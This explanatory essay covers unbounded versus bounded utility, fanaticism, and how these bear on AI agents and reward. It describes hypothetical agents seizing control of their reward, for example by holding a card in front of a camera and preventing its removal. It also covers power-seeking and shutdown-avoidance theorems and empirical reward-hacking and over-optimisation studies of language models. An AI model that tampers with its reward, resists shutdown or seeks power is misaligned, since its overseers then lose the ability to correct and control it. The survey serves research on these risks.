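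Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose fanaticism is false and some long shot is no better than a certain good. We don't know how much value life in the ancient Indus Valley contained. If our uncertainty about that value has the right shape, including it in both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the certain good, so that it is at least as likely to reach any given total of value and more likely to reach some. The long shot is then better. But suppose too that settled facts about the past don't affect comparisons between options. Then an agent who learned exactly what life in the valley had been like would judge the long shot no better than the certain good, whatever she learned. She must judge the long shot better now, even though she can predict that learning the facts would reverse that judgment.

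### Russell's reply

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, argues that the general principles behind these arguments are incompatible with fanaticism. The argument about distant lives relies on Separability, which says that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests Separability on a St Petersburg lottery with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives.

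1. Toss an extra coin. Lottery X creates one life if it lands heads, and one fewer than twice W's number if it lands tails. Lottery Y does the same with heads and tails reversed.
2. X and Y each create 1, 3, 7 and so on lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. W stochastically dominates both, so it is better than either.
3. By Separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.
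4. But X and Y always add up to exactly twice W's number. If only the number of lives matters, the two combinations are equally good, which contradicts step 3.

So stochastic dominance and Separability can't both be true if the number of happy lives is all that matters. A defender of fanaticism could avoid the contradiction by limiting Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the limited principle would still support the argument. But Russell asks whether we have any reason to believe the limited principle that isn't equally a reason to believe the general one.

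Separability can also survive in full if we drop the assumption that enough value in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Suppose total utility is the sum of two bounded functions, one for our part of the universe and one for the rest. Utility then has a ceiling, but distant lives have no effect on how we should rank our options. However, we have to accept a limit on how much value a galaxy can add, so moving happy people from one galaxy to another could make the world better or worse.

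The argument about the Indus Valley needs a different principle: if one option isn't better than another under any of the possible answers to a question, it isn't better before we know the answer. Fanatics violate this principle, much as Lin did with her two tickets. Fanaticism is compatible with the principle if we restrict it to questions with finitely many answers. Russell shows that a finite principle of this kind, together with the irrelevance of settled facts about the past and some further assumptions, implies fanaticism about either gains or losses.

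The exponential agent illustrates this result. It can ignore the past only if its utility function, 1 − e^(−x/10), also applies to losses, for which utility falls without limit. The ceiling prevents fanaticism about gains, but the agent is still fanatical about losses and would rather lose 10 units for certain than face a one-in-a-million chance of losing 144.

Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, concedes that the argument fails when it uses unrestricted Separability, but maintains that a more careful version can succeed. Any such version has to explain why distant lives are irrelevant to some gambles when they can't be irrelevant to all.

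### Ignoring very small probabilities

Instead of putting a ceiling on its utility function, an agent could ignore very unlikely outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. The simplest version treats any outcome as impossible if its probability is below some threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a rule of ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold depends on how finely we divide up outcomes. An agent might be offered an even chance of ten happy years, which could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If the agent counts these separately, it ignores them all and sees no value in the offer.

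Smith's preferred version doesn't rule out fanaticism. Wilkinson points out that when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, Smith sets the threshold for ignoring outcomes below the probability of the least likely one, so it ignores none of them. Smith's version helps with the St Petersburg gamble, but it doesn't stop an agent from giving up a guaranteed good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a finite prize.

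Beckstead and Thomas offer a better rule, tail discounting. The agent orders a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the worst and best portions up to a fixed probability, and maximises expected value over the rest. It considers the extremes only to break ties. Dividing an outcome more finely no longer matters, but the threshold causes problems. If it is one in 100,000, a slightly smaller chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a slightly larger chance of creating one. The agent will also still give up any certain good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

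Wilkinson argues more generally that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or treat gambles with the same structure differently. A ceiling on utility leads to the second problem. The woman trading with the devil prefers an even chance of 3 years to 1 year for certain, but not an even chance of 3,000 years to 1,000 years for certain.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems over a series of choices. Suppose a ticket wins a fortune only if two separate draws succeed, each with a chance of one in 1,000. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would sell the ticket for a cent, but if the first draw succeeded, it would pay a great deal to get the ticket back. Small risks can also add up. An agent that accepts 200,000 independent risks of death, each with a probability of one in 200,000, has about a 63 per cent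 chance of dying, even if it was right to ignore each one.

### Requiring only stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a more permissive rule. An agent must reject any option that another stochastically dominates, but may otherwise choose freely. On its own, this rule excludes few options. It would permit saving one life for certain instead of taking a 99 per cent chance of saving a million, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one.

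Tarsney argues that the rule requires much more of agents who care about the total value in the world, because they don't know how much there is already. Suppose an agent can add 1 unit of value for certain or take an even chance of adding 3. Neither option dominates the other. But the total also includes the value of everything the agent can't affect. Suppose this value is most likely to be zero, and each further unit above or below zero is 10 per cent less likely than the one before. Then the gamble is more likely to reach or exceed any given total, so the rule requires the agent to take it.

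But with the same uncertainty about the rest of the world, a gamble with a 10 per cent or lower chance of success never dominates a guaranteed unit, however large the prize. The gamble too often leaves the agent without the extra unit when the rest of the world has gone badly. This fits Tarsney's general finding that background uncertainty makes ordinary favourable gambles compulsory more easily than gambles on tiny chances of enormous prizes.

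However, the 10 per cent limit depends on the agent's uncertainty. If each further unit were only one part in a billion less likely than the last, the agent could be required to take a gamble with a two-in-a-billion chance of success. The agent's obligations therefore depend on its beliefs about lives it can't affect, which was Wilkinson's complaint about ceilings. Tarsney accepts that this seems implausible at first, but defends it. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because the rule permits an agent to refuse extreme long shots but doesn't require it to.

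The usual definition of stochastic dominance can also go wrong when some outcomes are incomparable. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell describes a writer who wants good coffee and a calm place to work, and can't say which matters more. One café provides both, only coffee, or only calm, each a third of the time. Another provides both two-thirds of the time and is closed otherwise. For each possible outcome, the second café is at least as likely to provide something at least as good, so it dominates. Yet if finding it closed would ruin her day, she should go to the first. Russell repairs the definition by comparing the chances of getting any outcome in a set, such as "coffee, calm or both", which the first café is certain to provide. Tarsney's examples don't need this repair, because he gives every outcome a numerical value.

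### Doubting the ceiling

In response to Beckstead and Thomas, the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) suggests that we can sometimes ignore formal decision theory without being irrational. The dying woman would then not have to follow a theory to absurd conclusions, but she would still have to either stop trading at some point or never stop. The three-way choice applies to any ranking of the tickets, whether or not she used a theory to produce it.

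She may also be unsure whether her utility should have a ceiling. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that it should, and 1 per cent confident that every extra year is equally valuable. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she treats this uncertainty like any other, and respects any comparison on which both views agree, her overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the two views' utility functions. However small the weight on the unbounded function, the sum is unbounded, so she is a fanatic, and a smaller weight only means that the devil has to offer her a larger prize.

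She could avoid this by acting on whichever view she thinks more likely and ignoring the other. She would then refuse the fourth trade if she were 51 per cent confident in the ceiling, but make all 50,000 trades if she were 49 per cent confident.

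## Does a reward-maximising agent ever have enough reward?

Theories of reinforcement learning usually limit the reward an agent can get at each step. If that limit is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent's return can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, the most it can get is 1,000. Without discounting, there is no limit on the return of an agent that runs forever.

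An upper limit on reward makes the mathematics easier. For example, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep rewards within fixed limits in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that they can average an agent's prospects over many possible reward functions. But an upper limit is almost necessary for some ideal agents, because they assign some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate.

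### Open minds and unbounded utility

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, imagines an agent facing an unknown environment that takes in a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its utility depends on what comes out. He assumes three things:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the outputs it has seen.
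- Some computable function puts a positive floor under these probabilities, although the probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its size never falls below that of some unbounded computable function. Any computable utility function without limits meets this condition.

He proves that the expected utility of k then doesn't converge to a finite number. Bounded utilities always have a finite average, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

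The proof depends on how fast the outputs of computer programs can grow. Number all programs, and let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for k, ignoring those that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each j, de Blanc takes the program that produced B(j) and builds from it an environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value at k. The probability of this environment has a computable lower bound as j grows, so B(j) is infinitely often large enough to offset it. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the expected utility, and the sum does not converge. The ever larger utilities come from environments the agent already considers possible, whereas Menger's version of the St Petersburg gamble needs someone to offer the agent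 ever larger prizes.

De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and care about their whole future sequence of perceptions. If such an agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every computable policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

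One attempted counterexample gave the agent a hand-picked list of possible worlds whose utilities grew slowly enough for the sum to converge. The counterexample fails because the agent must also consider functions that match the list on everything observed so far and then return enormous values.

A better objection is that the result depends heavily on the computable floor. Suppose the agent gives program n a probability proportional to 2^(−n)/(1 + m), where m is the largest utility, in absolute value, that the program yields on the first n inputs. Then every hypothesis keeps a positive probability and every input has a finite expected utility. But these probabilities have no computable floor, because the agent would have to know whether a program ever finishes to work out how much to reduce its probability. An agent with unbounded utility can therefore keep every hypothesis possible if it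 gives low enough probabilities to those with large utilities, but no algorithm could compute how low each probability should be.

De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. It could also have an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that generates its perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. He thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which an agent with capped and discounted reward already has.

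### Why a ceiling doesn't bring rest

Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made a million. If it counts them again and replaces any that are missing, it can raise the probability of success to 0.9999, which increases its expected utility by 0.0009. It can then gain another 0.00009 by checking the counting equipment. Nick Bostrom made an argument of this form in *Superintelligence* (2014) to show that an agent with a modest goal might still use resources without limit.

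This agent's utility function has a satiation point, and the agent has probably reached it, but it keeps working because it can't be certain. Its preferences over outcomes resemble those of the capped agent from the coin-flip example, but among the prospects it can actually secure, it always prefers a little more, as the exponential agent does.

The agent's future gains add up to at most 0.001, so a very small penalty for checking would stop it. If each round of checking lowered its utility by 0.0001, it would do the first round and skip the second. The doctor who pays for tests stops for the same reason. But the penalty has to be part of the agent's utility function, and this agent's utility depends only on whether a million paperclips exist. Using time, electricity or other people's metal doesn't lower its expected utility unless it could have used them better to make success more likely.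 Even if it were certain of success, it would have no reason to stop, because it would be indifferent between stopping and carrying on.

A reward-maximiser faces the same problem, even if it already gets the highest possible reward at every step. Suppose that reward is 1 and that at each step there is a one-in-1,000 chance that something switches the agent off for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. Cutting the risk to one in 10,000 would raise this to about 99, and the agent would go without reward for seven steps to achieve it. Its return can't exceed 100, which limits how much reward it will give up for security, but it will give up some as long as it can reduce the risk further.

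### Taking control of the reward

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker used a delusion box because it wanted only high reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent could do much the same even if it had to learn its goal from experience.

In one thought experiment, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by what the camera saw, since the two have always agreed so far. People may have meant to reward the agent for improving the world, but the agent can also suppose that they were pleased by the act of sending the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

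The argument needs several assumptions, roughly as follows:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so both explanations occur to it.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply, for example by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera.
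- If it has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that nobody can show to be impossible, including control of its reward.
- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people trying to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and holding up the card takes one step that the agent would otherwise spend working. If reward depends on the box, the agent loses at most 0.6. If it depends on the camera, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 at every step, which raises its return over 100 steps from 60 to 100. The test is worthwhile if the camera explanation has a probability above about 1.5 per cent.

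When the card works, the agent has a reason to keep it in place and to prevent anyone from removing it. By the argument about certainty, it also has a reason to keep reducing the chance of removal. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

The last two assumptions are disputable. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that an AI limited to a few simple actions might have no way to control its reward, but notes that internet access could give it many complex ones. It also compares resisting an advanced agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. Unlike a Go player, though, the people overseeing an agent may be able to unplug their opponent and change the rules,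 at least at first.

The third assumption matters most. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that a highly capable system would have a crude idea of what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o's answer was no, with an explanation of why this would be wrong. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people intend. But the agent with the camera also understands what people may have intended, because that is one of its two hypotheses. The important question is which hypothesis guides its actions, and a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence about that.

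### Power as a means to most ends

An older argument applies regardless of how an agent gets its reward. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He thought an agent that wanted only to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove anyone who might get in its way.

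Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of this idea. They measure an agent's power in a state by the reward it could get from then on by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. The measure excludes the reward for the agent's current state and adjusts for discounting.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a study, where it can stay or move freely between the study and a garden. If the reward for each state is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1, being off gives an average reward of ½ per step. The better of the study and the garden gives ⅔ on average, so the agent has more power in the study than when it is off.

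The theorem also holds for many other ways of assigning rewards. It requires a symmetry in the environment, namely that the agent's options in the study contain a copy of its options when off. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every path available from "off" into a path available from the study. Here, swapping "off" and "study" is enough, since staying off forever then becomes staying in the study forever. In Thorstad's simplified version of the theorem, whatever probabilities we give to different reward functions, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states give the study more power as give "off" more power. This is true for every discount factor below 1. A second theorem gives the same result for how likely each move is to be optimal, provided that the agent can't reach either region by some other first move.

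If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, for example, there are six ways to assign them to the three states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should enter the study in the four cases where one of the rooms has the reward of 3, and switch itself off in the other two.

Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, and conjecture that far-sighted ones would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorem covers only agents that act optimally, and trained systems may not do so even approximately. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore extends this work to a range of other ways of making decisions.

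Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that maximise expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes, rather than a sum of rewards. He asks what we could predict about such an agent if all we knew about its goals was that it wasn't indifferent to everything. He assumes that every utility function is possible, and that rearranging a function's utilities among the outcomes doesn't make it more or less likely.

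Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one path offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take the path with the wider range. If that range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take the wider path, because whatever lottery it would have chosen from the narrower range, the wider range contains one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will also accept some risk to get onto that path. Money might widen an agent's range in every direction if it raised the agent's chances of success at anything it tried.

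Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each. An agent happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option because it guarantees success, while the second has a ⅙ chance of failure. An agent happy with only one outcome prefers the second option because it succeeds half the time instead of a third of the time.

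These predictions work better for agents that could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected-utility maximiser would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would mean giving up a lot. But one agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without making anyone else worse off.

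### Is power worth pursuing?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to make it because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

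Gallow considers an agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He models her desires by assigning a random value to each way the world could turn out, independently of the others. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. This is because the value of an action with a certain outcome is one random draw, while the value of an uncertain action is an average of several draws. An average is less likely to be the highest value on offer.

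Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping the agent's present desires, and another towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Even the bias towards having more choices may not lead the agent to seek power. More plans begin with a move that keeps its options open, but those plans also tend to leave more to chance. In a comment on a draft of the paper, he writes that he has no idea which effect would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its desires. If so, a reward-maximiser could give up its goal without being irrational, although this doesn't give it a reason to do so.

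Gallow reaches different conclusions from Turner and Tarsney partly because he lets Sia care how an outcome comes about. Turner and Tarsney's results depend on comparing routes to the same states or outcomes. But if Sia enjoys calculating π, a world in which she interrupts her work to seize control of a power station differs from one in which she keeps calculating, even if both end with the same number of digits. Extra options are worth less to an agent the more it cares about such differences.

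Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone who claims that AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that the systems would want power enough to accept all the consequences of taking it.

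He raises three objections to Turner and colleagues. The first is that they establish the wrong premise. An agent trying to take over would probably resist being switched off, but resisting shutdown doesn't show that an agent would try to take over.

His second objection is that their reasoning implies an absurdly easy solution. Suppose we replace the "off" state with ten states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep, and it can move freely between them but never leave. The only other states are the two rooms, so if all twelve rewards are different, the highest belongs to a sheep-counting state in five-sixths of the possible arrangements. By the theorem, agents should tend to go there and stay. Either this works and the danger is easy to avoid, or it fails because any sensible agent would regard the ten states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

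Third, Thorstad argues that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards, because how likely an agent is to have certain values depends on how it learned them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many crimes against her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

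Turner and Tarsney could answer that their results are for people who don't know what values training has produced. Thorstad argues that developers know more than that, because they choose the training. Tarsney doesn't deny this, and says he has given no argument for treating the goals of future AI systems as anything close to random.

### Do these arguments need insatiable agents?

None of these arguments requires an agent for which there is always a better outcome. De Blanc's theorem needs unbounded utility, but an agent with unbounded utility can still have a satiation point, like the earlier agent that wanted exactly 10 units. Cohen and colleagues' argument works with a reward that never exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues assume finitely many states. Tarsney assumes finitely many outcomes, so Tarsney's agents always have a best one.

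Agents that are easily satisfied may still have less reason to seek power. Suppose that two of the three states in the study and garden example have a reward of 1, and the third has 0. If the two good states are the study and the garden, the agent should enter the study. If they are "off" and the garden, it should switch itself off, because going through the study to reach the garden wastes a step. If they are "off" and the study, both choices are equally good. The theorem still holds, because it says only that at least as many arrangements favour the study as favour switching off. Here the numbers are equal, so there is no longer a tendency to avoid shutdown.

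Insatiability also affects how much risk an agent will take. Suppose a bid for power has a 99 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything the agent has made. An agent that wants only a million paperclips and is 99.9 per cent sure it has them will not make the bid, however many more it could gain. An agent whose utility is simply the number of paperclips will make the bid if success would raise its total from a million to more than about 1,010,101.

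The first agent is cautious only because it is close to its goal. If it had only a 5 per cent chance of making a million paperclips by ordinary means, it would take the same gamble. Unless it had another reason to hold back, it would also make a bid for power that was almost certain to succeed. A satiable goal therefore does most to reduce the motive to seek power when the agent can already get what it wants by ordinary means.

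### Does a trained system want reward?

The reward-maximisers discussed so far in this section choose their actions to get reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent.

In a common training method, the system tries an action, and the training algorithm then makes that action more likely by an amount that depends on the reward. Suppose a policy turns left half the time. It turns left, the reward is 1, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that it turns left 62 per cent of the time. The reward changes the policy, but the policy doesn't need to observe or represent the reward, and after training there may be no reward at all. A robot that gets reward for picking up rubbish might come to want clean floors, or might just have a habit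 of picking things up. If the robot never tampered with its reward during training, training never made tampering more likely.

On this view, the argument about the camera doesn't apply to every trained system, because it assumes that the agent treats its past rewards as evidence about what to pursue. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with one of that argument's authors, discusses whether such systems really optimise reward, and whether they "get reward" at all.

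Turner's objection doesn't apply to agents that choose actions by predicting reward. AIXI does this by definition, and engineers can build systems that learn a model of their reward and use it to plan.

A system may also come across opportunities to tamper with its reward while it is still in training. If it tries one and gets a high reward, the training algorithm will make tampering more likely, whatever goals the system had before. The objection is therefore strongest when there are no such opportunities or the system never tries them.

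A third reply is that training can't distinguish a robot that wants clean floors from one that wants reward as long as both behave the same way. But since both get the same rewards, those rewards favour neither robot. Which one emerges depends on what the training process tends to produce when several goals fit the data equally well, and neither side can settle that by argument alone. Cohen and colleagues' third assumption concerns the same question, but about an agent's beliefs rather than the training process.

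If Turner is right about a particular system, we can't tell from the limit of 100 on its return whether it can have enough of what it wants. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and where there were plenty of them, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. A cap on the reward for opening chests would not necessarily have limited the number of keys it tried to collect.

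## What do trained systems do when more reward is available?

Researchers can study what a system does when more reward is available without settling whether it wants reward. They need a score that is useful to raise only up to a point, and a separate measure of the purpose the score is meant to serve. Many of these experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

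### Quality rises and then falls

A reward model only approximates what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training relies on one too heavily. Because human judgments are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. The study then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold score to measure true quality.

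They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the responses drift from those the original model would have given. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the optimised system's responses, where p is a response's probability after optimisation and q its probability before. If every response the optimised system gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

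Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α is how strongly quality rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, quality has risen by 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain has gone when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising long after quality has started to fall.

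The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined less. More data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work gave no explicit law for the effect of data size.

The exact formulas for the curves are less certain than the fact that they rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

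Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in true quality. Such noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

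Best-of-n sampling produces the same rise and fall without changing the language model. Picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 responses will find ones that the proxy scores too highly, whichever model wrote them. Selecting for a flawed score is enough to produce these curves, so they don't show that the language model wants the score.

### Rare errors that pay enormously

Developers usually keep the new policy close to the original by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, quality was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

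Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a policy learns to give, one time in a hundred, a worthless response that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. This adds about 10 to its average reward. Raising the probability of such responses from q to p costs roughly p ln(p/q) in KL divergence, so the price depends on how rare they were to begin with:

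| New behaviour | Cost if scores above t had probability 1/t² | Cost if they had probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 1,000, one time in 100 | 0.09 | 9.95 |
| A score of 1,000,000, one time in 100,000 | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

Both behaviours add about 10 to the average reward. With the heavy tail, in the middle column, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, while nearly all its responses are unchanged and no better than before. An objective like this favours ever larger rewards at ever lower probabilities, much as a reckless agent does when the devil offers it tickets.

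If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

They also examined two publicly available reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the models overrated and found a passage that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that passage one time in a hundred would add about 13 to a policy's KL divergence and only about 0.02 to its average reward. So the catastrophic failure is proven to be possible, but they did not observe it in this study.

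Capping the reward for each response rules out gaining a high average reward through rare, enormous errors. If designers cap only the average, a policy could still approach the cap through such errors.

### Rewards that flatten out

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried a ceiling of the right kind. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response's score r with the score r₀ of a reference response from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reward is

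1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, 4 points higher gets 0.98, and 8 points higher gets 0.9997. Like the exponential agent's utility, the reward keeps rising with the score but never reaches 1. It ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as the raw score, but training on it gives different results because training depends on the sizes of rewards as well as their order.

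Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared PAR with seven other remedies after one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often each trained model's responses were better than those from before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length, and 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

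| Method | What it does | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | uses the raw score | 0.1 |
| WARM | averages the parameters of several reward models | 60.7 |
| ODIN | separates the score for quality from the score for length | 0.0 |
| Reg | adds a regularising penalty when training the reward model | 0.0 |
| Meanstd | standardises the score by its running mean and spread | 0.0 |
| Clip | cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 |
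| Minmax | rescales the score between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| LSC | takes the logarithm of a curve like PAR's, centred on a high reference score | 47.6 |
| PAR | flattens the score towards a ceiling | 70.8 |

A ceiling isn't sufficient, since Clip also limits the reward and failed completely, possibly because its limits rise with the average score. A ceiling isn't necessary either, because WARM has none and did fairly well. But in a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling on the raw score improved the win rate, which is more direct evidence that limits help.

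The gap between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent also overstates what PAR achieves, because it comes from comparing the models after plain PPO had already ruined one of them. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to improve the best version a developer could have saved during training. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

PAR's benefit also varied between models. Without PAR, the larger Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 training steps, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without PAR. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which, unlike PPO, doesn't train a critic network to predict the return.

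This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that large rewards make returns vary too much for the critic to predict, so the policy changes erratically. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. In the two models that collapsed, the reward model's score eventually crashed along with quality. Because these models lost the reward they had been gaining, they are poor examples of insatiable agents. The crash also suggests that PAR works partly by keeping training stable.

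### Holding a quantity steady

Language models can also receive rewards after training, as numbers in a conversation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether models account for the fact that too much can be as bad as too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, attempted four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model received the current state and all its earlier actions and rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

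In one task, each model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Each unit a model consumed raised the quantity and earned 1 point. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded.

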